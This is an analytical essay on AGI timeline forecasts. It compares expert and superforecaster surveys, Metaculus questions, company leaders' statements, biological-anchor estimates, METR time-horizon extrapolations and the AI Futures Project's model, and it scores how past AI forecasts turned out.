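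In LEAP's AGI forecast, from the same wave, superforecasters and experts both gave an 80% chance of recognised AGI before 2100. If it arrives by then, the superforecasters' median year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. The superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour programming tasks with 80% success earlier, by 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public.

The institute's main definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, but a footnote in the same report describes the event as exceeding "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard, so a panellist who had the footnote in mind would reasonably give a later date.

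Having to settle the question by a vote causes a different difficulty. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous writer titotal criticised an earlier LEAP question, in which panellists predicted what share of the panel would later choose a "rapid progress" scenario. The institute had reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. But someone who expects 23% of the panel to choose that scenario might be almost certain that it won't happen, just as a candidate polling at 45% can have very little chance of winning. The institute corrected its wording.

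The AGI question avoids this mistake because panellists give the probability that a majority will agree, but their answers still depend on what they expect other people to think. A panellist who thinks AGI will exist in 2035, but that most colleagues won't call it AGI until 2042, should answer 2042. The argument over GPT-6 Astra in September suggests that such delays could happen.

### Metaculus and prediction markets

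Metaculus users win points and reputation, not money. Each question states in advance what would count as a yes, and the site's staff decide when that has happened. The site combines users' forecasts into one, giving more weight to recent forecasts.

Its best-known AGI question is when somebody will publicly announce a single system that meets four conditions. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it and try to identify it as a machine. It must score at least 90% on average on a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, with no subject below 75%. It must solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first try. It must also control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model car from the instructions.

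In February 2026, the combined forecast from nearly 2,000 responses gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The median forecast was once 50 years away. The February figures predate GPT-6 Astra, so they are a poor guide to what forecasters think in December.

Current models can easily handle the exam and the programming problems, so the remaining difficulty is mostly in the Turing test and the model car. The 2033 median may therefore largely reflect when forecasters expect robots to have enough dexterity to assemble the car. None of the conditions tests whether a system could do a job for a year, so the forecast could prove right or wrong whether or not most office workers still have their jobs.

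On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. This works badly for distant events. Suppose a contract pays $1 in 2040 if AGI has arrived, and a trader is 90% sure that it will have. If the trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere, the contract is worth only about 52 cents today, which read as a probability would mean roughly even odds. A trader who expects AGI to bring ruin or enormous abundance has even less reason to buy the contract, because the dollar would be of little use afterwards. Some markets pay interest on stakes, which makes up for the lost earnings but doesn't make the payout more useful after AGI.

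AI systems are now another source of forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. He thinks this removes many of the old frustrations with prediction markets and Metaculus, which cover few questions and have problems with the wording of their criteria. But he says researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to less traditional questions. The date of AGI is a very untraditional question, because there are no earlier cases to check a forecaster's record against.

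### What company leaders say

In October, Hassabis forecast AGI in two to three years, which points to 2028 or 2029. Kanchwala reports that a *Wall Street Journal* profile gave his estimate from earlier in 2026 as three to five years, while other outlets quoted longer ones. He has clearly shortened his forecast, but it is less certain by how much or how quickly.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" was two to three years away, or January 2027 at the earliest. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in the same month that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites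 Clark's forecast as part of its evidence that AI progress may accelerate.

These dates help to raise money and attract staff, which is the obvious reason to discount them. Selection matters too, even if everybody is sincere, because people who think AGI is a century away seldom found companies to build it. Selection also affects some of the industry's critics. In a discussion of the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, one reader pointed out that people lead work on AI safety because they are worried, and probably also expect AGI sooner than other experts do.

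On the other side, company leaders see models months before the public does, and their employees are saying similar things. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, says that those companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". Hype would be an odd explanation, because the signatories wanted governments to develop ways of slowing the process down.

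Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over the previous eighteen months, a good rough rule would have been to assume that whatever company leaders predicted within six months would take six to eighteen. If the delay grows in proportion to the forecast, Hassabis's two to three years becomes two to nine, or 2028 to 2035. If leaders are up to a year late regardless of the forecast's length, it becomes 2028 to 2030. Eighteen months of data is too little to tell which rule is better for longer forecasts, but even the more sceptical one gives a date well before LEAP's.

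### How much of the spread is real disagreement

One forecast in the table rests mainly on a model of AI progress. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all the AI Futures Project's forecasters now thought a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much. At that point, a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the best human researchers without AI.

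| Who | When asked | What has to exist | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | September 2026 | AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Already exists |
| AI Futures Project forecasters | November 2026 | AI researchers better than a team of the best human ones | Probably 2027 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | 2027 to early 2028 |
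| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | AI that can build its own successor autonomously | 60% by end of 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus users | February 2026 | One system that passes four tests, including building a model car | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Panel majority agrees that AI beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 50% by 2047, if before 2100 |
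| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | The same | 50% by 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| AI researchers, both questions merged | Autumn 2023 | Either of the two above | 20% by 2048, 80% by 2103 |

Definitions explain part of the spread, since the same people give very different answers when the target changes. Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament on existential risk gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060. The organisers later asked about AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour fully, or to change the world as much as that would. The superforecasters gave a 13% chance that it would exist by 2070, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*.

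AI researchers disagree a lot about the date of HLMI even when they answer an identically worded question. Among those asked in the fixed-probabilities framing, about 15% gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within seven years, by 2030 or earlier, while another 15% or so thought it would take at least fifty years, until 2073 or later, to reach that probability. They probably didn't realise how far apart they were, since only 10% of those asked told Grace and colleagues that they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the date.

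Profession explains very little of the disagreement on the LEAP panel. In its first three waves, only 32 of 408 comparisons between groups such as economists and industry staff showed a statistically significant difference, hardly more than chance would produce.

If definitions explained most of the differences between dates in the table, the strictest definitions should have the latest dates. LEAP and Metaculus could both be right, because a system could pass Metaculus's four tests in 2033 and still be worse than a good accountant at accounting. LEAP and Hassabis are much harder to reconcile, because Hassabis has a stricter definition but an earlier date. A system with every human cognitive ability, including those of the most exceptional people, would easily beat a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of non-physical tasks. It might at first cost more than LEAP allows, and the panel might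 take a few years to agree that it was AGI, but those delays are unlikely to add up to two decades.

Some of that gap may come from timing. LEAP's panellists answered five months before Hassabis did, and forecasts can shift in that time. Between August and November, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher from around the end of 2028 to 2027. Hassabis also gave no probability, and LEAP's experts give AGI a one in four chance of arriving by 2039 if it arrives this century. But his definition is more demanding than LEAP's, so the gap would probably have been wider if he had answered LEAP's question.

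## Dates from trends and models

A forecaster can calculate a date instead of asking people for one. The method is to pick a quantity that grows fairly steadily, decide how much of it AGI would need, and work out when the trend will reach that amount. The arithmetic is easy, but people disagree about what to measure and how much of it is enough.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, based the forecast in her 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* on computing power. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation training such a system would take by comparing it with the amounts that brains and evolution have needed.

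A human brain may do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, though estimates range over several powers of ten. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain does roughly 10²⁴ operations while a person grows up and learns a profession. At the high end, Cotra put the computation of all the nervous systems in evolutionary history at about 10⁴¹ operations. If a dollar buys 10¹⁷ operations, roughly the price in 2020, the first amount costs $10 million and the second about ten billion times the world's annual output. Cotra put most of her probability on amounts in between, which she estimated from how much training a neural network with roughly the brain's computing power would need.

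She then estimated how much computation developers could afford. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two or three years, and companies would keep spending more on their largest training runs. Her probability of transformative AI by a given year was the probability that it would need no more computation than somebody could buy by then. That probability reached 50% around 2050.

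If lower prices and better algorithms each halve the cost of a training run every two and a half years, the cost falls tenfold in about four years. A forecast that overestimates the training requirement a thousandfold would therefore be about twelve years too late, or less than that if spending also grows.

Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs reveals very little about the amount the other needs. He pointed out that Hans Moravec had reasoned from the brain's computing power in 1988 and arrived at about 2010. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, replied that the method was more useful as a loose bound on the date than as a precise estimate. That seems right, but a loose bound is not much help to anyone choosing between 2030 and 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved her median earlier, to about 2040, partly because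 she had adopted a lower target: she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be transformative enough.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures what AI can do rather than what goes into building it. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) starts from the observation that AI agents seem to struggle more with carrying out many actions in sequence than with any single step. If so, a task's length is a reasonable measure of its difficulty. A model's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human takes.

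METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it. Staff assemble self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score. They pay professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do them as quickly as possible, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) Then they run an AI agent six times on each task, check whether it cheated, and fit a curve to the results:

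*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)ᵇ)

*P*(*t*) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a human time *t*. *H* is the 50% horizon, because the formula gives one half when *t* equals *H*. The number *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *P* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon, *H*/4^(1/*b*). If *b* is 0.86, for example, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon.

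A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and the odds on individual tasks vary widely. When METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at two hours and seventeen minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed on another third. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in an hour.

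METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) recalculated the horizons of fourteen models with a larger set of 228 tasks, and the first four rows below come from that paper. The fifth row is the estimate Cotra discussed in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), after she had joined METR. The last row comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), a news report on METR's November update.

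| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a work week | Not given |

The intervals are wide for recent models because METR was running out of tasks that they couldn't do. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and people had been timed on just five of those. For the rest, METR relied on estimates. In May it warned that measurements above sixteen hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of the human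 times in the new set are estimates too.

### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, the time until it reaches a target is

*t* = *D* × log₂(*H*\*/*H*₀)

where *D* is the doubling time, *H*₀ is the present horizon and *H*\* is the target. The logarithm counts the doublings still to come.

Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase every year. The calculation starts from a 40-hour work week in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or fifty times as long, so reaching it takes 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months. An AI should therefore complete half of all year-long tasks by May 2028. The next table repeats the calculation for a shorter and a longer target, and for two other doubling times from *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's faster figure for models released since 2024 and its slower figure for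 the whole period since 2019.

| Target | Doubling every 2.9 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 6.4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | March 2027 | April 2027 | October 2027 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | January 2028 | May 2028 | September 2029 |
| A forty-year career (80,000 hours) | May 2029 | December 2029 | July 2032 |

One formula therefore gives dates more than five years apart. Using it to date AGI requires knowing which row AGI belongs in, and nobody has a good way to choose. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what horizon corresponds even to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. In April, Kokotajlo cut the 80%-success horizon he required for that milestone from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At the four-month doubling time he was using, that change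 brings the date forward by about six months.

If the doubling time stays short, the choice of target matters less than it seems to, because the forecast date depends on the logarithm of the target. Getting the target wrong by a factor of ten shifts the date by 3.3 doublings, which is a year at the current rate but 21 months if the doubling time is 6.4 months.

The logarithm also limits how much errors in measuring the present horizon affect the dates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for failed human attempts and for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. A systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that would shift the dates in the middle column by only about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.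 ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could have biased the results.

Changing the tasks has a larger effect. When METR switched from its old task set to the new one, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because METR had also re-tested fewer models. Over the 5.6 doublings to a working year, this change in measurement alone brings the date forward by more than six months.

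Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fits a more flexible curve to the same 228 tasks and finds that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Crossing that flat stretch may explain part of the rapid growth between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it can't explain the growth since then, because the later models were already past it.

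### Why the trend might speed up

People don't have a fixed length of task beyond which they fail. They can spend decades on a cathedral or a vaccine, handing over to others as they go. An AGI that matched them at every length would have an infinite horizon. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is coming, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

Doubling the length of tasks AI can complete may also get easier as the tasks get longer. Somebody who can plan a month's work, notice mistakes and recover from them has most of the skills needed for two months' work. Going from one year to two may therefore require very few new abilities, fewer than going from one minute to two. And if AI speeds up AI research, each doubling should arrive sooner.

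A small change in the formula can shift the dates substantially. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a working year after 16 months and a forty-year career after 25, compared with 20 and 40 months under a steady exponential. Infinitely many doublings would take 36 months in total, so on these invented numbers the horizon becomes infinite in September 2029, before the steady exponential reaches the length of a career.

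Measured doubling times have shortened. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put them at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in the first part of 2025. But a one-time speedup looks much like continuous acceleration. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January figures, attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once such training takes up a large share of computing budgets and becomes harder to expand.

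METR compared several curves in March 2025 and found that a plain exponential fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The newest figures don't clearly support either curve. The November doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) shows no slowdown from the long-run rate, but it is no shorter than the 89 days that METR measured in January for models since 2024. The two figures come from different tasks, so the comparison is rough. The choice between the curves still depends mostly on which argument someone finds convincing.

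### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks are unusually tidy. The instructions are complete, nobody needs to be consulted, and a program checks whether the result is right. The horizon also corresponds to what a new hire or freelancer, rather than somebody who already knows the project, could do in that time. METR found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

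Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons derived from METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. AI succeeded 80% of the time on real tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes long at Google, according to Faisal's account. The horizons derived from the chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the chart predicts.

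A constant gap of 33 times is five doublings, so it would push every date in the middle column back by 18 months. That would be a serious correction, but the method would still work. A growing gap would be worse, because the horizon for real work would then have a longer doubling time, and no fixed delay would correct the dates.

The size of the gap is disputed. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, estimates that the horizon for randomly selected tasks inside AI companies is only two or three times shorter than METR's, and reports no sign that the gap is growing quickly. For large programming tasks whose results are easy to check, it estimates a horizon about twenty times longer than METR's. Naam considers some objections to his own figures, including that Anthropic may be well ahead of the two companies he studied and that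 some of the tasks may have been impossible. The second objection could matter a lot for the horizon at 80% success, because if a quarter of the tasks that employees hand over are impossible, even a perfect worker would never reach 80% at any task length.

In its November report, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The 50% horizon for that work, meaning the length of task that agents complete half the time, is therefore probably a couple of hours rather than a work week, but it is rising quickly.

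Work that depends on judgement is harder still to place on the chart. In one of METR's new tasks, models had to design a test of AI that METR's researchers could use. According to Faisal, staff judged none of the designs good enough to use, though Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" and every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers.

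METR's best defence is that it measured other kinds of work and found similar exponential growth from different starting points. If that continues, weaker abilities will lag by a fixed number of doublings, and a forecaster needs only that number. But METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several powers of ten. At 3.6 months per doubling, a thousandfold difference is a three-year lag, so the forecast date depends heavily on which task comes last.

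### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project tries to calculate a date without assuming that the horizon will keep doubling at the same speed. Its model simulates the leading AI company, using projections of the company's computing power and research staff, plus estimates of how much AI speeds up coding and how good AI is at *research taste*, or choosing which experiments to run. Together these determine how fast *effective compute* grows, which is the computation that goes into training, adjusted upwards for better algorithms. More effective compute makes the AI more capable, which speeds up the research and raises effective compute further.

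Each forecaster supplies a range for each uncertain input. The computer draws a value from every range, runs the simulation, and repeats this many times. The spread of arrival dates is the forecast. The forecasters then adjust this forecast by hand for things the model leaves out. The first major milestone in the simulation is the arrival of the Automated Coder, and the simulation then continues to AGI and superintelligence.

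In the original version, METR's time horizon determined how much effective compute an Automated Coder needed. The model therefore still required choosing a horizon, and better projections of computing power can't determine which one is right.

Newspapers have often misreported these forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, written in January 2026 in response to articles in the *Guardian* and elsewhere, identifies three kinds of mistake. Some articles implied that the group had been confident of reaching AGI or another milestone in 2027. Some compared the group's old *modal* year, the single most likely one, with a new median. With a long tail of late dates the mode comes well before the median, so the comparison makes a forecast seem to slip even if nobody has changed their mind. Others took the website's default output for Kokotajlo's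 view, when it used Lifland's numbers. These are the medians in the group's own publications, with AGI meaning AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
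| April 2026 | AGI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

The forecasts got later during 2025. By April 2026 the median AGI dates had moved about a year and a half earlier, reversing only part of the delay. The AI Futures Project attributed this partly to METR's new set of tasks and partly to newer models that continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

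### Using productivity and revenue

By August the group had found two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. The one it prefers uses *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the forecasters extrapolate uplift minus 1:

*t* = *D* × log₂((*U*\* − 1)/(*U*₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Reaching 20 would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. Raising the target to 32, the full model's central figure, delays the date only until September 2028. The method is attractive mainly because such a change moves the date so little, and because people disagree less about the uplift needed than about the horizon needed.

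They disagree more about the uplift that programmers already get. Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at 4 in an April survey, whereas a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who rely on AI were less willing to take part. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, a present uplift of 4 gives September 2027, while 1.04 gives the spring of 2030. The doubling time is just as uncertain. Employees' answers rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling about every two months. The group lengthened that to three and a half months because one unusually strong model had inflated the last figure, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again to five out of respect for other researchers' opinions.

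The revenue method links the leading company's revenue to its models' score on a capability index, a single number for overall ability. Revenue has so far risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it first had an Automated Coder, then work out when revenue will reach that level. They expect growth to slow from tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold. Revenue is public and hard to fake, but it also depends on prices, competition and how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

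Kokotajlo was struck that horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weak evidence, because he chose the uncertain numbers in all three estimates. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing numbers. They also publish the model so that anyone can try different ones. Critics can then see exactly which judgements they reject, which a survey answer doesn't allow, but the judgements may still be wrong.

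### The November revision

In the autumn METR investigated Anthropic from the inside and estimated that it was making progress about twice as fast as before, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), led to the largest revision the AI Futures Project has made this year.

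Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration of progress due to AI. This is a stronger claim than that AI makes employees 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power, which faster employees can't increase. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

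The group responded by keeping only the simulated histories that showed a 1.7-fold acceleration by then. In those, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. Also requiring the histories to match a smaller acceleration in May makes the date later, because it rules out many of those with the steepest growth. Several simpler calculations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

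Discarding more than 96% of a model's runs because they don't match a measurement of the present is legitimate if the measurement is right, but the remaining runs may match it for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for what they had got wrong and reached no strong conclusion. Most of their simpler extrapolations, which don't rely on the full model, also point to 2027.

Those extrapolations still depend heavily on evidence from one company. METR cautioned that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam called the secrecy irresponsible for a company that expects its own AI to double the pace of progress. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up.

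## How predictions of dates and of order have turned out

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives or the forecast date has long passed. But researchers and forecasters have predicted dates for dozens of smaller events, from winning at poker to solving famous mathematical problems, and enough of these have happened to compare the predictions with the results.

### Early predictions

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky later disputed the quotation. People remember these two forecasts because they were bold and very wrong, so they are a poor guide to the typical forecast. An older prediction is more useful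 because it named several events. In 1957 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996, and IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Simon and Newell's dates were about thirty years too early, but they were right that the two events would come at about the same time.

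### Scoring the 2016 survey

In the first AI Impacts survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), AI researchers predicted when HLMI would arrive and when 32 narrower milestones would become feasible. A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could choose to pursue it and reach it within a year. The researchers expected 20 of the 32 to become feasible within ten years.

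Levermore (2023) checked the researchers' answers six and a half years later. Because the definition gives a laboratory a year to do the work, he used their forecasts of what would happen within five and a half years. He estimated that they had expected about 9 milestones, and he judged that 10 had happened, though he thought the true number could be anywhere from 7 to 15.

He graded the forecasts with the *Brier score*, which is the average squared gap between each probability and what happened:

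*B* = ((*p*₁ − *o*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *o*₂)² + … + (*p*ₙ − *o*ₙ)²) / *n*

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to milestone *i*, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random scores about 0.33. The researchers scored 0.21.

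Levermore then altered the forecasts to find out what the researchers had got right. Multiplying the forecast time to every milestone by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.27, and dividing it by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.29, so the researchers had judged the general speed of progress well. Shuffling the forecasts among the milestones gave 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the researchers also knew which areas would progress fastest.

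They did know something about that, but less than the 0.31 suggests. Levermore tried only one random reassignment, and it was an unlucky one. He had rounded every forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%, and with those numbers the average over all possible reassignments is about 0.27. A better comparison is with somebody who knows nothing about individual milestones and gives each of them the same 28% chance, which is 9 in 32. That person would have scored 0.22, hardly worse than the researchers. (By Levermore's estimate, his rounding cost the researchers 5 to 10% of their score, so their real advantage was a little bigger.)

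The researchers had given eight of the milestones at least an even chance, and AI had reached half of those and a quarter of the other 24. The four likely milestones it missed were folding laundry and three kinds of game playing: *StarCraft*, *Angry Birds* and learning Atari games in twenty minutes. The six less likely ones it reached all involved working with text, code, sound or images, such as transcribing speech and writing Python. So the researchers predicted the number of milestones to within one, but were only moderately good at predicting which ones.

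### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

More recent forecasts cover shorter periods and use benchmarks, so their outcomes are harder to dispute. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey around the end of 2024. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected HLMI by 2030.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
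|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: computer-security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

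These are good forecasts, apart from the ones for cybersecurity and revenue. The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the top score from 2% to 24% soon after the survey began. The forecasters also predicted the order well. They expected the highest percentage in programming, followed by security, computer use and mathematics, and their only mistake was not expecting security to narrowly overtake programming. But the four benchmarks had started in the order they predicted, so anyone who assumed the ranking wouldn't change would have made the same single mistake.

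People who expected HLMI after 2030 scored slightly higher than people who expected it by 2030, but the difference was small enough to be chance. A forecaster's date for AGI is therefore a poor guide to how well that person predicts the next year.

The forecasts for 2026 have been much less accurate. Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, his forecast for the end of 2026 was 23%, again well above average, and AI reached 53% a year early. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it reached that length in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue rate of $90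 billion by the end of the year, and by Todd's count they passed $100 billion in July.

Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He attributes his own mistake partly to the faster trend that began in 2024. He didn't know whether it would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. But he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

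Company leaders look worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks the most prominent public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September, four were too early. These included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The one correct prediction was of a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a tiny and unrepresentative sample, but they are a reminder that optimists did unusually well in Todd's eighteen months.

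*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was one of the most aggressive scenarios of its time. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario with events by calculating a *pace* for each measurable prediction, where 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. In February 2026 the overall pace was about 0.65, so ten months of real progress had covered six and a half months of the scenario. More data raised this to about 0.75 in July, and by October Todd quoted a range of 0.7 to 0.9.

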